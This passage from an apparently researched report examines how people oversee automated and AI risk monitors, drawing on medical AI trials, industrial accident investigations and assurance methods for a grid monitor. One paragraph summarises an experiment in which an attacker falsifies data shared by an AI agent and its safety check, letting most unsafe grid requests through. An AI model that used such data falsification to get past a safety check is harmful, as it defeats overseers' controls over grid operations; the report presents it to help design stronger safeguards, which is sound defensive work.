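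The effect on later cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so.

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Two randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the totals were 420 with AI and 355 without it. Some of that gap may be chance, but many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives or lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done any harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Detection clearly rose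 for invasive cancers, which is somewhat reassuring because they are generally the more dangerous kind.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a laboratory study of the same task, gave a very different result. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, the share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. When radiologists had first read those mammograms in ordinary screening, they had found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The radiologists in the study were probably readier to report cancer because it was so common, as in the visual-search experiments, and an AI calibrated for ordinary screening probably moved them closer to their usual caution. A control room that tested its operators with a danger every few minutes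 could get similarly misleading results.

The Swedish result transfers only partly to banks and power grids. The trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and it tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show which helped. A radiologist can study a mammogram without the image changing, whereas a grid operator's problem may get worse during the check. Money launderers, unlike tumours, change their methods to avoid detection. Follow-up also revealed many of the cancers that the radiologists and AI had missed, but a bank may never learn which cases it missed.

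The way the trial used AI may transfer to other fields better than its numerical results. The software added alarms to the radiologists' usual work and also shifted their time from low-risk mammograms to high-risk ones. CAISO's reviewers could divide outage requests similarly, with one person reading those that Genie rates as routine and two reading those it rates as risky. Somebody would still read every request, including any that Genie wrongly rates as routine.

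### Colonoscopy without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at how well doctors screen patients without AI once they are used to it, which the Swedish mammography trial did not test. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, at random.

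The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

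Critics doubt that AI caused the drop. Although the days with AI were chosen at random, the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. In January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits might explain the drop.

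The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference. The very uneven drop is a more serious problem. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those centres had merely been lucky in the first period. The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas or cancers, though these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

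A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the detection rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

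| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced Norwegian doctors clearly gained from AI, and after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept none of that gain once AI was removed. The results make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors. But larger polyps are easier to see, so the trial could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Another limitation is that three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

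Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish drop may therefore be a habit of waiting for the software's marks, which fades once the software is gone. This is only mildly comforting for a control room, where operators would use their monitor nearly every day. When it failed without warning, they would be in the position of the Polish doctors on a day without AI, because even a habit that fades within weeks would persist during the outage.

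In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one part. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

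People who learn the job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill to do it without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these doctors detect more adenomas. How well they perform without it after training is still unknown, and the review lists this as the priority for future research. Banks and grid companies will face the same question as they hire people who have never worked without a monitor.

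### What helps in practice, and what a trial would need

The pairing seems to help most when experts can examine the evidence themselves and soon find out whether the monitor was right. Air traffic controllers can do both, and so can radiologists, because further tests show fairly quickly whether a suspicious spot was cancer. Money-laundering investigators can study a customer's account but may never learn whether a report led to anything. It also helps if the monitor directs experts' attention to difficult cases but still leaves them some work on the easy ones, as in Sweden. Working regularly without the monitor is a sensible precaution, though none of these studies tested whether it preserves skill.

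Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of a risk monitor in finance or energy. HSBC's figures compare two systems at different times, while the evidence on GridOptions and Genie comes from a usability test and a pilot. A bank could run a proper trial fairly easily by randomly assigning customers to the old rules or the new model, then having investigators review the alerts without knowing which system raised them. With nearly a billion transactions a month, HSBC would have plenty of cases. Finding out what both systems had missed would be harder.

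Grid companies would struggle to record enough dangerous events for a similar trial. The Swedish trial included 775 cancers, and a grid with four dangerous hours a year would take almost two centuries to reach 775 such hours. A trial would have to use more common events, such as line overloads or faulty outage requests. CAISO, for example, could have staff review a random half of its new outage requests with Genie and the other half without it, then compare how many faults they catch in each group. It could also plant some faults to reveal what staff miss in both groups.

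The Polish study points to a problem with that design. Before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% on days without AI and 25.3% on days with it, so comparing only those later days made AI appear to help. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had made the doctors in the comparison group worse. A grid company should therefore measure its reviewers' performance before the tool arrives and, if it can, keep one group of reviewers who never use it.

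## Accident investigations

Trials measure ordinary work and seldom include a disaster. Accident investigators reconstruct days when monitoring failed, using recordings, computer logs and interviews. The first four accidents below did not involve AI, but in each, a machine monitored something dangerous and people had to interpret its signals or lack of signals.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003) put the number of people in the affected area at about 50 million. The inquiry's final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence for the control room of FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble started:

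| Time | What happened | What the operators knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls while processing an alarm and produces no more | Nothing tells them that it has stopped |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected five minutes earlier | They have no alarm for it, and an operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then the backup that took over the stalled program | Computer staff get automatic pages but do not tell them |
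| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | They do not know |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it | Nobody asks them whether the alarms work |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects | The regional coordinator calls four minutes later about a possible overload |
| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree and disconnects | A minute later, an operator tells the computer staff about the alarm problem |
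| 16:06 | Another line fails and the uncontrollable cascade begins | They have not cut off any customers to relieve the grid |

Only some functions had failed. The system was still collecting valid readings, so the operators could have found the trouble by checking their screens one at a time if they had known they needed to. Clues to the failure included flat lines on the wall charts, where the pens had stayed at the last valid reading, and screens that sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the normal one to three. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the charts. The alarm software had also failed before, but FirstEnergy had no alarm to report such a failure.

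A second monitor might have caught the problem. The regional coordinator, MISO, ran a state estimator every five minutes. Soon after midday, an analyst turned off its automatic timer to fix a data error, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still could not reach a solution because it treated a disconnected line elsewhere in Ohio as in service. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The two monitors failed for unrelated reasons, but their failures overlapped because each lasted for hours. Detecting a failed monitor quickly therefore matters as much as having a second one.

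The operators erred mainly by omission, though at first they had very little information to contradict the silent alarms. Neighbouring utilities, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own staff then called with such information, but the operators relied on their outdated picture of the grid and discounted what the callers said.

The label also leaves out the computer staff, who knew that the servers had failed and could have told the operators. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". That is fair, but one of those decisions was to run an alarm system that could not report its own failure, and that flaw can be fixed technically.

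### The Marshall pipeline spill

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an Enbridge crude-oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. The alarms worked, but the company's control centre in Edmonton, Canada, took three shifts to discover the rupture. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened in the control centre during those shifts.

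Three alarms appeared almost at once. Within about five minutes, software that compares the expected flow of oil with the measured flow also raised a severe leak alarm. A specialist in this software attributed the alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that also distorts the calculation. The alarm then cleared by itself, as leak alarms did whenever a shutdown stopped the flow, and the operators stopped worrying. The next shift's operator later said that nobody had mentioned the alarms at the handover.

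That operator restarted the pipeline at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarms returned within eight minutes. Enbridge required staff to shut a pipeline down if they could not clear a column separation in ten minutes. A shift lead instead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe, and staff pumped for about an hour. The operator told a colleague that either the pipe had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". Oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart.

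The staff then called a supervisor. The analyst on duty described the alarms as "false" because the software was unreliable when there was vapour in the pipe, and the supervisor told the staff to try again. They pumped for another half hour from 7:20 a.m., but the pressure just beyond Marshall hardly rose. Before going off shift, the operator said that something about this "feels wrong".

In the morning, a new operator reviewing the data noticed the sharp fall in pressure from the evening before. A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager was not convinced, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and was content for them to restart the line. But residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for natural gas and found none, and the dispatchers never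 contacted Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m., a gas company worker called to report oil in a creek, and Enbridge closed the valves around the break within about a minute.

About 843,000 gallons escaped, 81% of it because of the two restarts. Without them, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. By late 2011, Enbridge put the clean-up cost at about $767 million.

This was underreliance, though the staff had some reason to doubt the alarms. One analyst said that column separation accounted for three of the five calls in a typical shift, and a pipeline expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* said that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. But the staff also had other signs of a leak, since the pipe would not hold pressure and a large amount of oil was missing. The land around Marshall was fairly flat, which made column separation there unlikely,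 and the pipeline had only three earlier recorded alarms from column separation, none near Marshall.

The label also fits badly because the staff relied too much on the analyst, whose job was to judge whether the software was working. The written instructions left the decision about running the pipeline to the operator. If the software was unreliable, its output could not establish whether the pipeline was safe, but calling its alarms "false" treated them as evidence that it was. The restarts were harmful actions, but they were not commission errors in the usual sense, because no machine had recommended them.

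Enbridge introduced the ten-minute rule after a 1991 spill in which staff also blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. One operator said that by 2010 staff were used to exceeding the limit. The NTSB also found that Enbridge trained its operators individually rather than with the analysts and shift leads. Operators practised responding to leaks on a simulator that lacked the leak software's alarms. The NTSB recommended training the whole team together twice a year, with those alarms included.

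### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket, on the way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

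About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading since its last known location. The autopilot could not detect the change, as the NTSB explained in a letter about the accident, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. These slowly pushed the ship off course to the west-southwest.

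To catch bad positions, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and, as another NTSB letter describes, would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. The check works when the GPS position comes from satellites. With the antenna disconnected, the autopilot was comparing two dead-reckoned positions, which agreed because neither allowed for the drift. This is an extreme case of the shared errors described earlier. Comparing the GPS position with the reading from the ship's Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio stations on land, could have exposed the error.

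Other warnings went unseen or were switched off. MarineLink reports that a light on the GPS receiver kept flashing to show the loss of signal, but the receiver was in the chart room, where the officers seldom went at sea. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the crew had left the depth alarm set to zero since Bermuda. At its proper setting of three metres, it would have sounded as the ship crossed other shoals before the grounding.

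Commission is the closest label, since the ship followed a wrong position. But the officers' conduct looks more like complacency, because they took no new action on bad advice and instead let the autopilot continue without checking it. The missing alarm adds an element of omission. The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge as the probable cause, but it also blamed weak international standards for training crews and for designing, installing and testing such systems.

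The receiver's makers intended it as a stand-alone device, so a light on the front was a reasonable way to warn someone looking at it. Once the receiver fed an autopilot, it had to send the warning along with the position. The NTSB concluded that the receiver's output should have indicated to other equipment whether the position came from satellites or dead reckoning. An AI monitor has the same weakness if it receives only a number, without any indication of how old or reliable it is.

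### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened when the software went into use on 1 August.

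The eighth server still contained an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated it. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the server began processing customers' orders but could not detect when it had filled them, so it kept sending more.

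In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but their screen did not show the limit, raised no alarms and ran late when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades had come from. While the system was still trading, the technology team tried removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

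The ignored e-mails are better explained by organisational failure than by underreliance among staff, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff did not normally review them. A message works as an alarm only if someone is responsible for reading it and knows how to respond. The SEC found that Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure and gave staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

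The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask more broadly what would stop other bad orders. Still, "organisational failure" could also describe the other three accidents, so it is more useful to say which step failed. At Knight, people noticed the danger within minutes of the 9:30 opening but could not diagnose it, and nobody stopped the trading in time. A better detector would have helped before the opening, but after that the firm needed an automatic cut-off. This supports the earlier argument about financial crises, that people cannot be the emergency stop for a machine that trades this fast.

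### Training, design and organisation

Training, equipment and management all contributed to each of these accidents, so their effects are hard to separate. Kahn and colleagues try to separate them using three sets of cases from outside finance and energy.

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's Autopilot to show how users' beliefs matter. Autopilot steers a car but requires the driver to stay alert. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president tested it and admitted to missing motorway exits while absorbed in e-mails and calls. The driver who died had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts through a software update, but provided no training.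 The regulators opened a new investigation the following April. Kahn and colleagues say it is not yet clear how well the changes work, but people who have learned to ignore one alert may well ignore the next.

Of the two main makers of large airliners, Airbus sets limits that the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing's limits warn the pilot but allow an override. Both approaches have good safety records, and both have failed. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down, but did not explain it properly to pilots, who then reacted differently from how the company had assumed. Two 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on an Air France Airbus, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, despite an explicit warning among many others. The pilots also had little practice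 at recovering from such situations because the automation normally prevented them, much as Bainbridge had predicted.

The most interesting comparison is between two organisations with similar machines. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles and can fire with or without human approval. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews with rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people. In some of these, the system was waiting for human approval, and an operator made a commission error by approving a target that the system had wrongly identified.

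The Navy taught its crews to rely on their own judgement and to expect equipment to fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. This was underreliance, and it killed far more people than the Patriot errors did.

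Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies shape automation bias. That is plausible, but a few shootdowns 15 years apart, in different wars, are weak evidence. Stress may explain the Vincennes shootdown better than Navy training does. The cases do show that teaching people to distrust a machine can be as dangerous as teaching them to trust it.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators study cases that ended in accidents, so their reports cannot show how often a habit leads to one. In 2010, Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Several operators said that most leak alarms came from column separation or faulty instruments. The investigators examined 17 hours on a single pipeline, which is not enough to tell whether the staff were unusually careless or were following a routine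 that had almost always worked before.

Successes leave much less of a record. An operator might prevent an accident by doubting a screen that shows no alarms, phoning a neighbouring utility and discovering that the alarm system has failed, but no accident investigation would record this. If such catches are common, accident reports make people look worse at supervising machines than they are. Missed warnings that happen not to lead to an accident may also go unreported, which would bias the record the other way.

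Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The SEC does not say how many other automated messages were received that morning by the people who left the 97 e-mails unread. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that, according to an adviser to the head of the US energy regulator, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand would have kept the trouble in Ohio. That may well be true, but it was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, and the operators had no alarms to suggest that anything was wrong. If an operator had made the cut and it had worked, the only visible result would have been a local blackout for which the operator could be blamed.

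An investigator's purpose also affects the findings. The SEC was enforcing a rule about brokers' risk controls, so it looked for missing controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The NTSB looks for causes in order to recommend changes, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Investigators also have to work with uncertain records. A FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not tell whether the operator wrote it at the time or added it later.

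These accidents do not show how often AI monitors fail, but some of the weaknesses would carry over. A machine-learning detector can stall as silently as FirstEnergy's alarm software, and its warnings can end up in an inbox that nobody reads. A language-model assistant in the place of Enbridge's analyst might have offered a plausible, harmless explanation for every alarm, or it might have pointed out that a vapour bubble was unlikely on flat ground and that most of the oil was missing. Its response would have depended partly on whether anyone had asked it to rule out a leak first, which Enbridge's own procedures did not always require.

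## Assurance: what would have to be shown

FirstEnergy could have discovered before August 2003 that its alarm software could not report its own failure, and Enbridge could have noticed that its simulator lacked the leak alarms. An assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, should expose such gaps in time to fix them. Its writers break one broad claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attach evidence to each. Critics can then challenge a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the system is trustworthy in general.

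### A case for one grid monitor

The grid monitor in the earlier calculations checks the grid every hour, misses 5% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe hours. The grid has about four dangerous hours a year, and operators miss 20% of them when they work without the monitor. Suppose the company wants to claim that its control room will be safer with the monitor. It would have to support five smaller claims:

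| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the stated dangers | Back-tests and simulated events | Real events are few, and the list of dangers may be incomplete |
| Operators respond well to it | Tests with planted misses and false alarms | Operators may be more alert in a test than at work |
| The team beats present practice | A comparison with the same control room before the monitor arrived | The company may never have measured present practice |
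| Operators notice when the monitor fails, and can manage without it | Drills in which engineers stop the monitor or feed it old data | Drills cover only failures that somebody has thought of |
| All this stays true after updates | Repeat tests after each change | Many small changes can add up |

To test detection, the company has to define what counts as a danger. It might count any hour in which the loss of one line would have overloaded another. Engineers can check this afterwards with corrected data, so they can find the monitor's misses even when no line failed. Without such a definition, harmless misses go uncounted and the monitor's record looks better than it is. The company should also list what the monitor does not cover, such as cyberattacks, so that operators know the lack of an alarm doesn't rule those out.

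The rules for approving AI systems proposed in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) would make such a case harder to fudge. The company would have to set the acceptable miss rate before the test. A claim with too little evidence would count as unresolved, not safe. A safeguard would count only after somebody had tested it, and for serious dangers at least one tester would have to come from outside the team that built or runs it. The rules are untested, and a company could follow all of them and still run poor tests, as Srivastava acknowledges.

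Control-room software breaks down often enough that the claim about failures needs evidence. According to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020*, companies reported 521 events involving energy management systems between October 2013 and April 2019, nearly eight a month. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. A simple precaution is to send a fake dangerous reading through the monitor every few minutes and sound a separate alarm if the monitor does not flag it. In 2003, this would have exposed the stalled alarm software within minutes. The fake reading has to follow the same route as a real one, from the meter to the screen, or the check will miss faults in whatever it skips. Operators must also be able to run the grid until the monitor is working again, so some drills should last for hours and take place on busy days.

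Srivastava would attach each test result to the exact version of the model, data and settings that produced it, and give it an expiry date. An update would invalidate only the results that depend on what changed. Replacing the language model would invalidate the tests of the monitor's diagnoses, but a test of a separate backup alarm could remain valid. This seems sensible, since few companies would repeat every test after every change. But the rules don't yet deal with a long run of small changes, each too minor to require a new test.

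### Three hundred dangers, or 75 years

The claim about detection runs into a statistical obstacle. If a monitor's true miss rate is m, its chance of getting through n independent dangers without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medicine has the same problem with rare complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a classic 1983 warning that seeing no events does not prove there is no risk. For a grid with four dangerous hours a year, the rule gives these waiting times:

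| To show a miss rate below | Dangers in a row without a miss | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 29 | 7 |
| 5% | 59 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 |

Even a good monitor would probably fail the 75-year test. If its true miss rate were just under 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 299 dangers. To have a 75% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.1%. A single miss would lengthen the test to about 473 dangers, or 118 years.

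The calculation also assumes that the dangers are independent and the monitor stays the same. Four dangerous hours in one storm are closer to one event than to four. If the company retrains the monitor every year, each version faces only about four dangers, and a version that caught all four could still have a miss rate as high as 53%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests for harmful AI behaviour. If the harm is rare enough, no feasible test that finds nothing can give useful reassurance, so other kinds of evidence are needed.

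False alarms are much easier to measure because safe hours are so common. If the monitor raised 88 independent false alarms in a year, the company would know the false-alarm rate was between about 0.8% and 1.2%. A buyer should therefore be wary of a supplier who offers precise false-alarm figures as proof that a monitor catches dangers well.

Showing that the team beats present practice is also easier than showing that it almost never misses. If operators now miss 20% of dangers, the team could show it does better by catching 14 in a row. But the company has to know how often its operators miss dangers now, and few will. If it watched 14 dangers before buying the monitor and operators missed three, their true miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 51%.

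Companies could save time by pooling their records. Twenty similar grids with the same monitor would together face 300 dangers in less than four years. Pooling assumes that the monitor works equally well on every grid and that companies are willing to tell each other about its misses.

### Simulated events, shadow mode, staged release and backups

A simulator can produce 300 dangers in a few weeks. The results are useful only if the simulated dangers are as hard to detect as real ones. In the earlier example with easy and hard dangers, engineers who simulated only the easy kind would measure a miss rate of 1% when the real rate was 5%. It helps if people other than the monitor's developers invent the simulated dangers, or if a program generates failures and attacks, as in AI4REALNET. But a simulator that uses the same network model as the monitor will reproduce any mistakes in that model.

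Planting simulated dangers in the live data tests the real equipment and the people on duty. The planted readings have to look real, as the planted threats at airports do, and they have to be rare, or operators will start to expect them.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes shadow mode, in which the monitor runs but nobody acts on its output, as a good way to find out how often real conditions fall outside the training data. A year in shadow mode would also measure the monitor's false-alarm rate, though engineers would need to check each alarm carefully, because a correct warning could look false if an operator fixed an overload before it became serious. The company could also begin to see whether the monitor and the operators miss the same dangers. But shadow mode shows how the team will perform only if operators behave the same way once they can see the alarms, and the experiments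 on overreliance give good reason to doubt that.

In a staged release, a company gives the monitor a small role and expands it if the results are good. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) sets out such a sequence for software that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks. The developers first replay data with planted attacks, then run a shadow pilot, and finally allow limited real use. A grid company could start by using its monitor for next-day planning in one region.

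This assumes that serious problems will appear while the monitor's role is still small. A six-month trial would include about two dangerous hours, and a monitor that missed half of all dangers would have a one in four chance of catching both. Complacency may also take longer than six months to develop. Even a small role can have large consequences. Srivastava points out that restricting a system to 5% of cases limits how often it can do harm but does not prevent it. On a grid, a missed overload in one region can black out several others.

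An independent backup alarm protects against a missed danger only if it catches some of the dangers that the monitor misses. Srivastava recommends allowing for the worst case, in which it catches none of them, until a test shows otherwise.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured how much shared data can weaken a safeguard. In a simulated local grid with many solar panels, an AI agent's requests had to pass a safety check based on the physics of the grid. When an attacker falsified the data that the agent and the check shared, the check approved 95% of unsafe requests. A check that also used readings from separate customer meters approved 3.1%, but it rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them close to the voltage limit. When the attacker adapted to this second check, 20% of unsafe requests got through. Xia also cites experiments in which separately written programs failed together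 more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A company should therefore test what happens when the monitor and its backup both lack good data, as might happen in a storm.

### Testing operators with the monitor

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that testing an AI system by itself measures something different from testing it with people. Because tests with real participants are slow and expensive, the paper recommends them mainly for systems close to deployment. A grid monitor that has passed its simulations would be at that stage.

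The participants should be the company's own operators, doing their usual calls and switching work, because people catch most failures when they have nothing else to watch. The company should measure their performance before the monitor is introduced, so that it can compare how they do without the monitor, with it working, and with it failing unannounced. The planted failures should include a missed danger, a false alarm that other readings contradict, a wrong diagnosis and a frozen screen. Srivastava would give no credit for human oversight without such a test at a realistic workload. The claim of oversight also fails if the person has no power to block or reverse an action.

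Two measurements matter most: how often operators catch a danger that the monitor missed, and how often they dismiss a true alarm. If operators catch 48 of 60 dangers that the monitor does not flag, the true share is probably between 68% and 89%. Since the monitor misses only 5% of dangers, the ones that operators also miss add between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points to the team's miss rate. If operators dismiss 3 of 60 true alarms, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 14%, which would add between 1 and 13 points. Because this second range is much wider, the company should plant more true alarms than unflagged dangers, unless it suspects that the monitor is much worse than its average on some kinds of danger.

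The hardest condition to meet is that dangers be as rare in the test as they are in real operation. This monitor gives about 23 false alarms for every true one, so a realistic test with 60 true alarms would need nearly 1,400 false ones. A single control room would take 16 years to receive that many. The test therefore has to make dangers more common, which will probably make operators readier to respond. The company could estimate this effect by testing some operators with a danger every week and others with one every two months. If those who see fewer dangers dismiss a much larger share of true alarms, the company should expect still worse results at the real rate of four dangers a year.

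*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* recommends having the same analyst do matched tasks with and without the AI. This removes differences between individuals, but using AI on some days may affect performance on days without it, a problem raised by the Polish colonoscopy study.

In a trial, operators working without the monitor may still use other AI tools. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with people from 27 critical-infrastructure organisations, who described informal use of public AI tools as widespread, including among operational staff. They reported no safety-critical deployments, but an operator might still use a chatbot on a phone to look up a procedure during a trial, so researchers should record which tools participants actually use.

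### Signs of decay

Good results in the first year may not last. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recommends tracking how people use an AI system as well as how accurate it is. The measures include how often people accept its output, how often and how well they explain their disagreements, how thoroughly they check the evidence, and how many planted errors they catch in blind tests. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, was writing about nuclear safety reviewers, but the same measures would suit a control room.

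Near-total approval is a warning sign, but attentive operators will also approve nearly everything if the monitor is nearly always right. The approval rate is more informative when the company knows the monitor's error rate. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, 500 approvals in a row almost certainly include at least one mistake. Shorter review times are also ambiguous, since people get faster with practice, but they are worrying when operators approve a recommendation in ten seconds and would need forty to open the readings behind it.

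A decline in how well staff work without the monitor is harder to explain away. To measure it, the company has to run regular exercises with the monitor off and compare the results with those from before it installed the monitor. Stein adds that the old tools, data and manual procedures must remain available, or nobody will be able to work without the AI when they have to.

Someone other than the operators should track these measures, because people may not notice that they understand less, as the formaldehyde plant experiment suggested. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers look for patterns over days or weeks. Decay is mostly visible at the systemic level. Planted errors are a better test than approval rates, because staff who know that managers are tracking their approval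 rate may reject a few harmless recommendations to look careful.

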